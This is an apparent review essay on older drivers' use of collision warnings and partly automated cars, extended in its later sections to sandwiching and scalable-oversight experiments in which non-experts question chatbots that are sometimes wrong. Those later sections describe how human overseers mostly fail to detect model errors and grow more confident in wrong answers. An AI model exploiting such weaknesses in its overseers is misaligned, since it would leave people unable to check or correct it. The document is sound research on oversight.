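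The evidence that older drivers gained less from the warning is very weak. Lester and colleagues analysed 13 drives, and only five had the warning on, three by older drivers and two by younger ones. They compared how fast the two groups responded with the warning on. The older drivers were slower, a marginally significant difference, but they had also been slower without the warning, so they could have gained just as much from it. No driver hit the pedestrian, so the study could not measure crashes avoided.

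The age difference in gains disappeared when the team tested 39 younger and 37 older drivers in *Forward Collision Warning* (Aksan, Sager and colleagues, 2016). The warning was a bar that flashed when the car was four seconds from a collision at its current course and speed, followed by a tone at two seconds. The average benefit was small for everyone, and its confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.03 seconds to a gain of 0.19 seconds, so the warning may not have helped at all.

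The drivers' behaviour when the warning came suggests why. Younger drivers were already braking in 42% of cases and still accelerating in 23%, while older drivers were braking in 26% and accelerating in 38%. People with better vision, movement and mental ability were more likely to have started braking, so the warning often came too late to help them. The weaker drivers had more to gain from it, but they also had more to do in response, since someone who is still accelerating has to stop before they can brake. Aksan and colleagues suggest giving the first alert earlier than four seconds.

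Other simulator studies have had better results for older drivers. Kramer and colleagues, in *Influence of Age and Proximity Warning Devices on Collision Avoidance* (2007), tested several kinds of warning, with and without a distracting task. Drivers aged 60 to 82 benefited as much as younger ones and sometimes more. Warnings that combined sound with a visual signal worked best. *Impact of AR Head-Up Displays on Driver Performance and Safety*, a more recent experiment with younger and older drivers, also found that adding sound to visual displays improved performance. Sound can reach a driver who is looking elsewhere, so it helps with the first step, noticing.

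Most of these experiments provide little evidence about how drivers respond to bad warnings. The Iowa lane warnings appeared only when the car was actually drifting, so drivers never had to judge whether to believe them. Eby and colleagues describe a test-track study in which older drivers kept the same distance from the car ahead however many false alarms they received. They interpret this as tolerance. The drivers may have been usefully patient with an imperfect device, or they may have failed to adjust their trust in it, and following distance alone can't distinguish the two.

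### Two warning systems at once

A driver with less attention to spare could find two warning systems harder to use than one. Earlier research on younger and middle-aged drivers found that a forward collision warning led them to keep a longer distance from the car ahead, but the effect was smaller when they also had a lane warning, probably because the lane warning drew their attention.

Souders and colleagues (*Aging*, 2020) looked for the same problem in 128 older drivers. Each drove a simulator for about 25 minutes with a forward collision warning, a lane departure warning or both. Neither following distance nor the drivers' ratings of their workload differed significantly between the combinations. Drivers with the forward warning had more time left before a collision when they approached the critical event. The lane warning did not reduce weaving within the lane.

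The study had 128 participants, many more than the Iowa experiments, and its results make severe overload from two systems unlikely. But it had no younger group, so the comparison with younger drivers relies on earlier experiments that may have used different routes, warnings or instructions. That comparison cannot show that older people cope better with two systems than younger people do.

### Six months on real roads

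A simulator drive lasts minutes, and people know that someone is watching. Shichrur and colleagues instead fitted a commercial warning system to the cars of 42 Israeli drivers for six months. Sixteen were aged 65 to 83, and 26 were 55 to 64. For the first two months, the system silently recorded unsafe events, such as following too closely or leaving the lane without signalling. It then gave warnings for two months and was silent again for the last two.

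The warnings did not significantly reduce unsafe events per hour or per kilometre. The hourly average rose over the six months, though not significantly. The researchers also filmed head movements at intersections without traffic lights, to see whether drivers looked where they should. In their statistical model, drivers' looking improved at T-junctions, turns and four-way intersections, but worsened at roundabouts and merges.

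The raw figures barely support that pattern. For drivers going left, improper head movements were already close to zero at T-junctions and four-way intersections before the warnings began, so there was almost nothing to improve. At merges to the left, the share of improper head movements fell from 30% to 26%, although the model showed deterioration there. The two age groups did not differ in how well they looked for traffic, but the younger group was aged 55 to 64, so the comparison did not include young drivers.

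The largest change was in the over-65s' driving time. They averaged 39.1 hours in the first two months, 79.1 hours with warnings on and 37.7 hours after the warnings stopped. The younger group showed no such rise, which counts against a seasonal cause. Shichrur and colleagues infer that the older drivers trusted the system and felt able to make trips they would otherwise have avoided.

More driving benefits someone who has been giving up trips, but it can also increase the number of unsafe events. If hours double and the rate of unsafe events per hour stays the same, the number of events doubles too, and a study that measured only the rate would miss the increase. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 16 older drivers and no control group, and the researchers did not report the event rate separately for the over-65s.

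Other road tests have been more encouraging about safety. Eby and colleagues describe two American field tests, each with roughly 100 drivers, in which forward collision warnings improved safety for all participants. But the oldest drivers were only 70, and the period without warnings always came first.

Warnings about speed on curves had different results on test tracks and ordinary roads. On a closed course, 24 drivers aged 60 and over came closer to the appropriate speed after a warning than 24 young drivers did. In two studies of everyday driving, each lasting about a month, such warnings did not significantly change how people drove through curves.

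### Drivers missing from the studies

This research seldom includes the people most likely to have trouble with a warning. The first Iowa study was meant to include people with a range of cognitive impairment, but it excluded anyone whose score on a screening test suggested dementia. Participants also had to drive at least an hour or 50 miles a week. Of the 70 people tested, 15 were left out of the analysis because the simulator made them sick. Shichrur and colleagues excluded people with signs of cognitive impairment, depression or lasting neurological conditions, and recruited volunteers who lived independently.

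Because of these exclusions, the older drivers' results are probably better than they would be for their age group as a whole. The exclusions also narrow the range of ability, which makes it harder to detect whether ability affects the gain. Even if healthy 77-year-olds gain as much as 35-year-olds, 77-year-olds with dementia may not.

NHTSA has published one of the few tests with separate results for at-risk older drivers. A system warned people who were about to drive through an intersection where they should have stopped. Failures to stop fell most among the at-risk older drivers, but the difference was not statistically significant. This hints that weaker drivers can gain most when a warning calls for one simple response, stopping, and even a late stop keeps the car out of the path of other traffic.

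Researchers at Western University in Canada are studying whether benefits last when older people use warnings repeatedly. In their trial, NCT06437665, they plan to give 68 drivers aged 65 and over a series of simulator sessions with lane and forward warnings and cruise control. The registry copy on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Tech-wise Driver (Technology Acceptance of Targeted ADAS for Older Adults)*, lists the trial as still enrolling and gives no results. Its description includes a control group that trains without the technology, but its summary lists a single group in which everyone receives it. Without the control group, the researchers could not separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of practice in the simulator. The trial has no younger participants, and it too excludes people with neurological conditions that would prevent them from driving.

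## Partly automated cars: taking over, and trusting the system too much or too little

In a Level 2 car, the driver supervises a system and has to take over when it makes a mistake, whereas a driver who receives a warning is still driving the car. According to *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, about 28% of new cars registered worldwide in 2024 had a Level 2 system.

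This is the driving case closest to AI oversight. The driver sees long stretches of correct behaviour and only an occasional error, often with no signal that anything is wrong. According to the same paper, prolonged passive watching weakens vigilance, and drivers may come to trust a system more when it needs only occasional correction. A rater who checks hundreds of mostly accurate chatbot answers faces a similar problem. The driver's job is harder in one respect, because a rater can reject a bad answer, while a driver has seconds to correct the error by driving well.

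Some people use these systems because their own driving has become difficult. Rose (2026), in *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety*, reports that older drivers, including an 89-year-old in Colorado, are using Tesla's supervised automation to keep driving longer. Safety experts warn that the company may be overselling what its cars can do. Drivers who depend on the automation may also struggle to correct its mistakes.

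### Taking over during a memory task

*The Impact of Working Memory Capacity on Takeover Performance Among Older Drivers*, a 2026 transport conference paper by Yan, Wang and He, tests whether working memory explains why some older drivers take over badly. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Twelve people aged 21 to 28 and twelve aged 56 to 67 took a standard working memory test, and a clustering program sorted them by accuracy, speed and age. It put the younger drivers in one group, with an average accuracy of 92%, and divided the older ones into a high-memory group (70%) and a low-memory group (41%).

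Each person then supervised a simulated Level 2 car travelling at 90 km/h on a highway. They could take their hands and feet off the controls. Meanwhile, they heard a number every 1.5 seconds and had to repeat the one before it. Four times they needed to take over, but the car never prompted them. They had learned the system's limits beforehand, such as its failure to detect stationary objects, and had repeated them aloud.

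| Average result | Younger | Older, high memory | Older, low memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from switching the system on to taking over | 158 s | 143 s | 80 s |
| Shortest time to collision after taking over | 8 s | 17 s | 38 s |
| Variation in speed during the memory task | 0.04 m/s | 0.27 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| Variation in lane position during the memory task | 3.5 cm | 4.6 cm | 10.4 cm |

Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if it kept the same speed and course, so a longer time means a wider safety margin. The low-memory group differed significantly from both other groups on all four measures, while the high-memory group did not differ significantly from the young group.

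Yan and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that older drivers with low working memory take over less well. The low-memory drivers took over sooner and kept wider margins, which the researchers interpret as caution. They kept a less steady speed and position, but this was measured during the memory task, when the car may still have been driving itself. The younger drivers' speed varied so little that the automation was probably in control most of the time. If the low-memory drivers switched to manual control earlier, some of their unsteadiness may just be the normal difference between a person's driving and a machine's.

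The sample is also very small. The average ages of the two older groups are consistent with eight people in the high-memory group and four in the low-memory one. The statistical tests appear to treat more than 1,100 measurements from 24 people as largely independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. The researchers recruited some participants from a university for older people and excluded anyone with signs of cognitive impairment. Most of the "older" drivers were under 65, much younger than the over-75s who gained least from automatic braking. Nobody drove the route without automation, so the study cannot show who gains from it.

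A larger simulator experiment, *Age-related differences in takeover performance* (2024), compared 42 older drivers (average age 65.5) with 40 younger ones (average age 37.2). Hazards appeared after 7.5 and 38.5 minutes of partly automated driving. The older drivers took longer to take over, made more abrupt manoeuvres and kept their lane less steadily. They were also less drowsy and paid less attention to other tasks, but this did not make up for their slower, rougher takeovers. Doing another task increased collisions.

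The slow takeovers in this experiment don't necessarily contradict the early ones that Yan and colleagues saw. Yan and colleagues timed takeovers from when the driver switched the system on, whereas takeover time is normally measured from when the hazard appears. A driver who distrusts the system may take over before anything goes wrong but may also respond slowly to a sudden hazard.

### Surveys of trust and use

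Older drivers might miss the benefits of assistance because they don't trust it. *In ADAS we trust* (Attuquayefio, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,330 Australian drivers aged 60 to 98, three-quarters of them men. Most found assistance features useful and easy to use. Drivers disagreed about whether the systems in their own cars were trustworthy and dependable, and many worried about failures. The feature they used most was ordinary cruise control, which Australian cars have had since the 1970s.

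UNSW's *Do Older Drivers Trust Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems?* summarises a later paper from the same university, which also reports positive attitudes but relatively low trust among more than 1,000 drivers with an average age of 72. The sample is so similar that both papers probably use the same survey, so the later one should not count as independent confirmation.

These answers do not show that older drivers trust the systems too little. Lane-keeping systems can fail in fog, on sharp curves or where the markings have faded, so a driver who doubts one may be right. The survey did not compare drivers' opinions with how well their cars performed, and it included no younger drivers, so it cannot show whether the doubts were related to age.

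Rare use doesn't always indicate distrust, either. Among drivers who seldom or never used a feature, the most common reason was that nothing had triggered it. Emergency braking, for instance, acts only when a crash is imminent. Other drivers didn't know how to use a feature or found its alerts annoying.

The AAA Foundation's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Older Drivers* reports on 2,374 people in the United States, aged 65 and over, who stayed in a study for three years. The average number of driver assistance features in their cars rose from 2.0 to 3.3, but people used them about as often as before. Averaged across features, the share who always used them rose from 33% to 36%, and the share who never did fell from 26% to 22%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance. By the end, about half had taught themselves to use the features, and roughly one in eight had never learned.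 Yet 73% thought the features made them safer drivers.

The features studied included hands-free phone links and navigation as well as warnings and cruise control. Only the 38% of the group who changed cars completed a second questionnaire. So the results are better evidence that older people get little instruction than that they distrust automation.

### Supervision on real roads

In *Exploring Driver Distraction in Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation*, Antin, Klauer and colleagues compared how people of different ages used Level 2 cars in everyday driving. Fourteen drivers aged 70 to 79 had a car for six weeks, and 82 drivers aged 25 to 54 had one for four. In the data the researchers analysed, the older group switched the system on 130 times in 370 trips, about half as often per trip as the middle-aged group. None of the older drivers used it for more than three hours in total.

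When the older drivers did use the system, they seemed to supervise it more carefully. They looked away from the road less often and for shorter periods than the middle-aged drivers, and were less likely to do something else while driving. But they exceeded the speed limit more often with the system on than with it off. They may have felt protected, or they may have used the system on faster roads.

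The older drivers' low use of the assistance features may have had little to do with trust. They lived in a largely suburban and rural part of Virginia, where they may have had fewer long highway trips than the middle-aged drivers, who commuted around Washington. Antin and colleagues also cite an earlier six-week study in which older drivers' trust in such features started high and stayed high.

### Experiments with unreliable automation

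Some laboratory researchers think the larger danger is that older people trust automation too much. In *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019) review experiments in which older adults over-trusted imperfect automation and suffered more from its errors than younger people did. They suggest working memory as a possible reason. People have to compare what the system is doing with what it should be doing to catch an error, and they also have to remember earlier errors and update their view of the system to calibrate their trust.

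They contrast these experiments with surveys about fully self-driving cars. In one survey, 41% of older adults said they would be very concerned about riding in such a car if no other kind were available, compared with 21% of younger adults. They suggest that older people trust moderate forms of driving automation too much and distrust the most advanced forms.

One of the driving experiments behind this view tested a system meant to reduce distraction. In *Driver Acceptance of Distraction Mitigation Strategies*, Donmez, Boyle and colleagues (2005) put 12 drivers aged 65 to 75 and 16 aged 35 to 55 in a simulator, where they judged whether sentences made sense while driving. When the car ahead braked or a curve approached, the system either advised them to stop judging sentences or blocked the task. The system worked perfectly on one day and was right only half the time on another.

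On a scale from −2 to +2, the older drivers' trust averaged 0.62 and the middle-aged drivers' −0.03. Trust in the perfect system averaged 0.38, and trust in the system that was right half the time averaged 0.11. The difference between age groups was more than twice the effect of halving the system's reliability. The journal version, *Drivers’ attitudes toward imperfect distraction mitigation strategies*, concludes that older drivers trust such technology more, even when it works imperfectly.

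This is good evidence of a difference in attitude, at least in a small group, but it doesn't demonstrate over-reliance, because a person can rate a system highly and still watch the road. Also, half of the trust score came from whether drivers thought the system had improved their driving, and the researchers believe that middle-aged drivers were annoyed by the interruptions.

Cotté, Meyer and Coughlin, in *Older and younger drivers' reliance on collision warning systems*, measured behaviour instead. They recorded how fast people drove in a simulator while an imperfect warning system was silent, since someone who counts on being warned may drive faster. Older drivers were slower throughout, but changes to the warning system affected both age groups similarly. This suggests the two groups relied on it to a similar degree.

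Outside driving, older people have even relied too little on automation. In *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, 45 young and 45 older adults searched X-ray images of luggage, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid flagged 90% of the bags with a target, but also 25% of those without one. It made only the younger adults better at telling the two kinds of bag apart, although both age groups judged it about equally reliable. The researchers infer that the older adults used its advice too little.

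People can judge such an aid's overall reliability correctly and still use it badly, because its alarms are right less often than its all-clears. Suppose 10 bags in 100 contain a weapon. The aid would flag 9 of those 10 and about 22 of the 90 safe bags, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be right. But about 98% of the bags it passed would be safe. Someone who trusted both equally would either believe too many alarms or waste time rechecking bags it had cleared.

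Few of these experiments report separate results for when the system was right and when it was wrong. In one laboratory study of older adults, people with better working memory outperformed the rest when the automation was right, but everyone did poorly when it was wrong. If the same is true of drivers, good working memory would help them use a system that is working but would not protect them when it fails.

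Failures also lower trust. Rovira and colleagues asked 86 younger and 52 older adults to read eight short stories about someone travelling in a self-driving car. The car failed in half of the stories, and readers trusted it less when it did. Their trust also depended on their age, the risk of the journey and whether the traveller was impaired. However, they were judging somebody else's imaginary journey. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, people judged the signals that automated cars display to pedestrians. Older participants trusted the technology more than younger ones (average ratings of 5.17 and 4.29). Across both age groups, trust rose from 4.75 to 5.32 after the signals worked properly and fell to 4.04 after malfunctions.

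The evidence that older people express more trust in automation they have tried is stronger than the evidence that they rely on it more. The older adults in the luggage experiment seem to have relied on the aid too little, and older drivers of real Level 2 cars kept their eyes on the road more than younger drivers did.

### Do people notice their own decline?

In the Australian survey, 90% of drivers rated their own driving as good or excellent. They may have been right, since only about 5% had crashed in the previous year and healthy, confident drivers may have been more likely to volunteer. Studies that compare self-ratings with road tests or other people's judgments are better evidence of whether drivers overrate themselves.

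People's ratings of their own driving vary by condition. *Driving with a neurodegenerative disorder*, a review, reports that people with Alzheimer's disease and their spouses both rated the patient's driving higher than independent evaluators did. Adult children's ratings were more closely related to how the patients drove. In one study of Parkinson's disease, patients rated their driving lower than healthy people rated theirs. Other research found that about 20% of people with either disease misjudged their driving ability.

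In *Stroke survivors show an overestimation of their on-road driving performance*, participants rated their own driving immediately after each of two road tests. They still overestimated how well they had driven, which suggests that a fresh memory of a drive isn't enough for people to judge it accurately.

People may also know about a problem without changing what they do. *Self-Perception and the Relation to Actual Driving Abilities for Individuals* describes research on older people with impaired vision. About 80% believed that avoiding certain situations would lower their risk of a crash, but 75% said they did not avoid them. The paper also cites evidence that older drivers compensated for a decline they were not necessarily aware of. Yan and colleagues' low-memory drivers, who took over early, could be an example.

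Self-awareness may matter as much as the decline itself. In *Self-awareness predicts fitness to drive among adults referred to occupational therapy evaluation*, it was the only significant predictor of fitness to drive. Mental and motor speed were not significant predictors, but the estimate for motor speed was so imprecise that motor speed could have a large effect or none.

### Why misjudging oneself misplaces trust

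A driver may know exactly how reliable a system is and still trust it too much or too little, because the decision to overrule it also depends on the driver's own reliability. Suppose a system chooses correctly between two actions 90% of the time. The driver knows this, and alone would choose correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in 26 of 100 situations. The system will be right in 18 of these (0.90 × 0.20) and the driver in 8 (0.10 × 0.80), so the driver would do better to defer to the system.

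Now suppose the driver wrongly believes they are right 95% of the time. They expect 14 disagreements and think they will be right in 9 or 10 of them, so they overrule the system whenever they disagree. In fact there are 26 disagreements, and they are wrong in 18 of them. A driver who really is right 95% of the time but believes the figure is 80% will instead defer to the system too often.

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites evidence that people rely less on technology as they gain experience and become more confident in their own decisions, but it notes conflicting findings on the effect of experience. A person who stays confident after their ability declines may reject help that has become useful.

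In a Level 2 car, drivers' overconfidence in their own abilities can also cause over-reliance. Drivers who expect to notice any hazard and react in time may feel safe looking away, even if they know that the system sometimes fails. Overconfidence could therefore lead one driver to take over needlessly and another to watch too little. The studies of self-rated driving did not measure how people used automation, so it is unknown which is more common.

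### Training and experience of failures

In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to teach drivers when to expect failures. They recruited 36 middle-aged and older people who had never used lane keeping or adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. One group read carmakers' manuals, and another read a short illustrated guide on a tablet. The third practised eight situations in a simulator, such as a motorcycle that the car might not detect or a lane closed off by traffic cones. Within a week, everyone drove a real car with both features for about 37 minutes.

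All three groups learned a good deal. On multiple-choice questions about what the systems could and couldn't do, the manual group's score rose by 49 percentage points after training and was still 46 points above its starting level after the road drive. The tablet group initially gained 18 points more than the manual group, but its lead was no longer significant after the drive. The simulator group did no better than the manual group. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions again.

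Older participants scored slightly lower overall than middle-aged ones, but the difference was not significant. This comparison doesn't show whether the two groups gained equally from training, and the published models don't test that.

On the road, older drivers left lane keeping on for 36 seconds longer each time they used it, and cruise control for 45 seconds longer. Zhang and colleagues see this as a possible sign of greater reliance. But the older drivers appeared to switch the systems on slightly less often, so they may have used them in fewer, longer stretches. The tablet group used both systems at least 1.4 times as often as the manual group, but this is an improvement only if they chose suitable moments. The researchers did not test whether training made drivers more likely to step in when a system failed, or less likely to step in when it was working.

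Knowing a system's limits may not be enough to change behaviour. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, notes that studies disagree on whether such knowledge affects trust and reliance. Zhang and colleagues cite research that suggests one reason: drivers tend to forget limitations they never encounter on the road. They also cite a study in which training that emphasised what a system could do made people overconfident, even though the information was accurate.

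Experiencing a failure has a stronger effect at first, but it may not last. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) gave people three simulated drives in a Level 3 car, which lets the driver do other things until they have to take back control. Trust dropped as soon as the automation failed, then recovered completely. Drivers also watched the system more closely once the failure began, but only temporarily. A full recovery of trust is reasonable after a one-off fault, but it is a problem if the failure revealed a permanent limitation, because the driver will be no better prepared the next time.

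## Non-experts questioning a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

A non-expert who asks a chatbot about contract law may not notice that an answer is wrong, because spotting the mistake takes much the same knowledge as answering the question. A driver supervising a Level 2 car, by contrast, can usually see that it is leaving its lane. Several experiments have tested whether non-experts can still get reliable answers by questioning the chatbot.

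### Sandwiching

Researchers call the usual design for these experiments sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an early test of it. The AI model's ability falls between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The non-experts try to get expert-level results out of the model without any help from experts, including anything experts have written. The experts check the results only after the non-experts have finished.

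Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any one doctor has read, but also on debunked studies and uninformed posts. The challenge is for people with no medical training to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a doctor or a textbook. Everyone would be in a similar position if AI systems knew more than any human, but here experts can still check the advice. If a method repeatedly passed that check on the first attempt, there would be some reason to trust it where no expert exists.

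*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design. A user without enough software expertise guides a model that drafts a requirements document, and an expert evaluator judges how closely the draft matches what the user wanted.

### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they didn't need experts to mark the answers. Some questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. Others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, which was too little time to read the story, so they had to rely on the assistant to find the relevant parts.

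The assistant was a language model from the AI company Anthropic. Participants could ask it anything. They could also reset the conversation, which cleared its earlier answers and let them test whether it would repeat a claim. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

| Share of answers right | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
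| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model achieved complementarity, meaning they did better than both people alone and the model alone. They led by about ten percentage points even with the model's best prompting method, which had it write out its reasoning 20 times and kept the most promising attempt.

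However, only ten people took part, five on each task, and the results include only four from each. Bowman and colleagues removed one person per task for being too good. One had scored 84% on MMLU unaided and the other 89% on QuALITY. A sandwiching experiment needs people who know less than the model can supply, so the removals make sense, but they also excluded the two people who could have shown how assistance affects the already competent. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the removals made it harder to observe cases where the model failed to help.

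Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn how much to trust the assistant. Real overseers of a superior system would not get this feedback. The feedback may not have mattered much, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

On MMLU, participants became overconfident when they used the model. Their average confidence rose from 54% without it to 80% with it, overtaking their accuracy. When the four participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

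Even careful questioning can fail to expose a wrong answer. One participant had to say which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The participant gave the assistant two of the possible answers, laissez-faire and authoritarian leadership, as true-or-false statements in separate conversations. The assistant rejected both and credited more democratic styles. The participant chose democratic leadership, but the correct answer was authoritarian. Resetting the conversation can expose a model that contradicts itself, but this one was consistently wrong.

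### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Bowman and colleagues thought that such cross-examination had helped. But when Recchia and colleagues (preprint 2025, AAAI 2026) went back to the transcripts, they found that participants sent an average of 5.6 messages on MMLU questions they got wrong and 4.5 on those they got right. Participants were right less often when they sent more than one message, and most often when they sent none. Transcripts from a replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

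This doesn't prove that questioning the model made people worse, because people probably ask more about hard questions, which they get wrong more often anyway. But Recchia and colleagues point out that some of the success could come from the much simpler strategy of answering a question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

As a rough test using the published figures, suppose each MMLU participant knew some of the answers and guessed among the four options on the rest. To score 57.2% alone, they would need to know about 43% of the answers, because 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 0.57. If they answered those 43% themselves and accepted the model's answer on the other 57%, where it is right 57.2% of the time, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or 75.6%. With the model's help, the participants actually scored 75.4%.

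The close match is partly luck, because the same rule would give about 80% if participants got as much out of the model as its best prompting method did. The calculation shows only that people could have achieved the whole MMLU gain without detecting any mistakes in the model's reasoning.

Under this rule, a person improves on the model only where they know the answer and the model gets it wrong. In the example, the person knows the answer to 43% of the 42.8% of questions the model misses, or about 18 questions in 100. The next table applies the rule to three people and three models, assuming each model is equally accurate whether or not the person knows the answer.

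| Answers the person knows | Alone | With a model that is right 57% of the time | With a model that is right 90% of the time | With a model that is right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 32.5% | 61.3% | 91.0% | 98.2% |
| 43 in 100 | 57.3% | 75.5% | 94.3% | 98.9% |
| 80 in 100 | 85.0% | 91.4% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The last row roughly describes the MMLU participant whom Bowman and colleagues removed. With the weakest model, the least knowledgeable person gains 29 points over working alone and the most knowledgeable gains 6. But the least knowledgeable person corrects only about 4 of the model's 43 errors, while the most knowledgeable corrects about 34. The rule therefore raises the lowest scores, but people who were already competent do nearly all of the overseeing.

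As the model improves, people have fewer errors to correct. The middle person adds 18 points to the weakest model's score and less than 1 point to the strongest model's. Even that small gain is probably an overestimate, because a model that misses two questions in 100 is likely to miss obscure ones, and someone who knows 43% of all the answers may know neither of those two.

The rule also works badly for overconfident people, who will overrule a correct answer just as an overconfident driver might overrule a reliable car.

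This explanation fits the QuALITY results less well. The number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy, and people could seldom know the answer beforehand because they hadn't read the story. But they could ask the assistant for a quotation and then search the text for it. Overseers can check an assistant this way without special knowledge, as long as they have a source they can consult and trust.

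### Questions that few participants could answer

Recchia and colleagues then gave their 192 participants questions too specialised for this rule to help much. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They gave a probability for each option unaided, then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, for as long as they liked and gave their probabilities again. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and recommended the methods that Bowman's participants had found useful.

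Half the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each option, before asking questions. This is a minimal form of debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides to a judge.

Each participant had four questions, exactly three of which the model had answered correctly when asked directly beforehand. Participants answered about 55% of questions correctly on their own and 71% after the conversation, still significantly below the model's own 75%. Those who saw the two arguments reached 73% and those who didn't reached 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

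Participants did much worse when the model was wrong. Each participant faced one question that the model had answered incorrectly, and 72 of the 192 participants (37.5%) answered it correctly. The overall average implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions the model had answered correctly. Without the model, participants got about half of all questions right. If they would also have got about half of the model's error cases right alone, then they over-relied on the model.

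Even the 72 successes overstate how well people detected errors. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. Twelve others had different explanations, such as participants entering an answer by mistake or learning nothing useful. In the remaining 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its responses, or both. Questioning the model therefore succeeded in about one in five of the cases where the AI was wrong.

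The conversations carried some information about whether the model was right. On average, the odds that participants gave to the model's original answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was correct, but also rose 2.2-fold when it was wrong.

### Who did better?

Recchia and colleagues looked at whether some people were better suited to the task. Accuracy was weakly correlated with numeracy (0.25) and with skill at judging logical arguments (0.15), but had no detectable correlation with two other reasoning tests. Numeracy did not significantly predict how much people gained from the model or how much they followed it. But each person answered only four questions, so individual scores depend heavily on luck and only a strong relationship would show up.

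Participants were poor judges of what they knew. When they said before the conversation that they were not just guessing, their answers were right 60% of the time. If the model was right on 75% of those questions, as it was overall, they would have done better to accept its answer than to keep their own, and "answer if you know" would have been bad advice for them.

Motivation made no detectable difference either. Half the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI model became more accurate by imitating their way of asking questions. They did no better than the rest, and nobody earned the bonus.

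### Online research and confirmation bias

In the first experiment, people spent a median of seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources. For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. Participants gave their initial probabilities, read an answer with reasons from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and revised their probabilities. Then they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final judgment. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

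The guidance did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer. In the first of two waves of recruits, the guided group did significantly worse. In the second wave, where people earned $15 for each correct answer and could research for longer, there was no difference. Experts who reviewed the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions would have led a non-expert towards the right answer.

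The unguided participants' average of 74% suggests that they caught few of GPT-4's errors. If they accepted 95% of its correct answers, they caught only about 11% of its wrong ones. If they accepted 90%, they caught about 26%. The two groups did not differ significantly on the cases GPT-4 got wrong.

Participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants' notes fit that explanation. One found nothing that specifically disputed a wrong answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". Others checked individual claims in the answer and took each one that held up as support for the conclusion.

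Even someone with no bias, though, could reasonably become somewhat more confident. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 30% of the wrong answers and, through misunderstanding, for 5% of the right ones. Anyone who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence from 75% to about 80%. This will happen with 17 or 18 of the 25 wrong answers, because the research could not expose their errors. Separating bias from weak research would require knowing how often a neutral person would have found the mistake. The two are about equally bad for oversight, since in both cases an overseer checks a wrong answer and becomes more confident in it.

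The guidance may even have made people less discerning. Both groups moved equally far towards GPT-4's wrong answers, but the guided group moved less towards its correct ones.

Prior knowledge did not clearly help. Neither professional experience in medicine or law nor having learned an artificial language significantly predicted how much probability people gave to the correct answers. This is a weak test, because few participants had such experience and the analysis covered all four subjects together. For example, a nurse's training might help with the surgery questions but not with the other 36.

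Ten extra people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, the same as the assisted groups, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of them. This difference would be expected if the assisted groups deferred to GPT-4, which scored 75% itself, because deference would raise the weakest researchers' scores and lower the best researchers' scores. But the unassisted group was very small, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random, so the contrast is only a reason to run a larger experiment.

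### The case for optimism

Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods, and they caution that their results provide little evidence about how promising scalable oversight is in general. One of the methods partly succeeded. In the first experiment, participants who read arguments for both options were significantly more accurate than those who didn't in cases where the AI was wrong.

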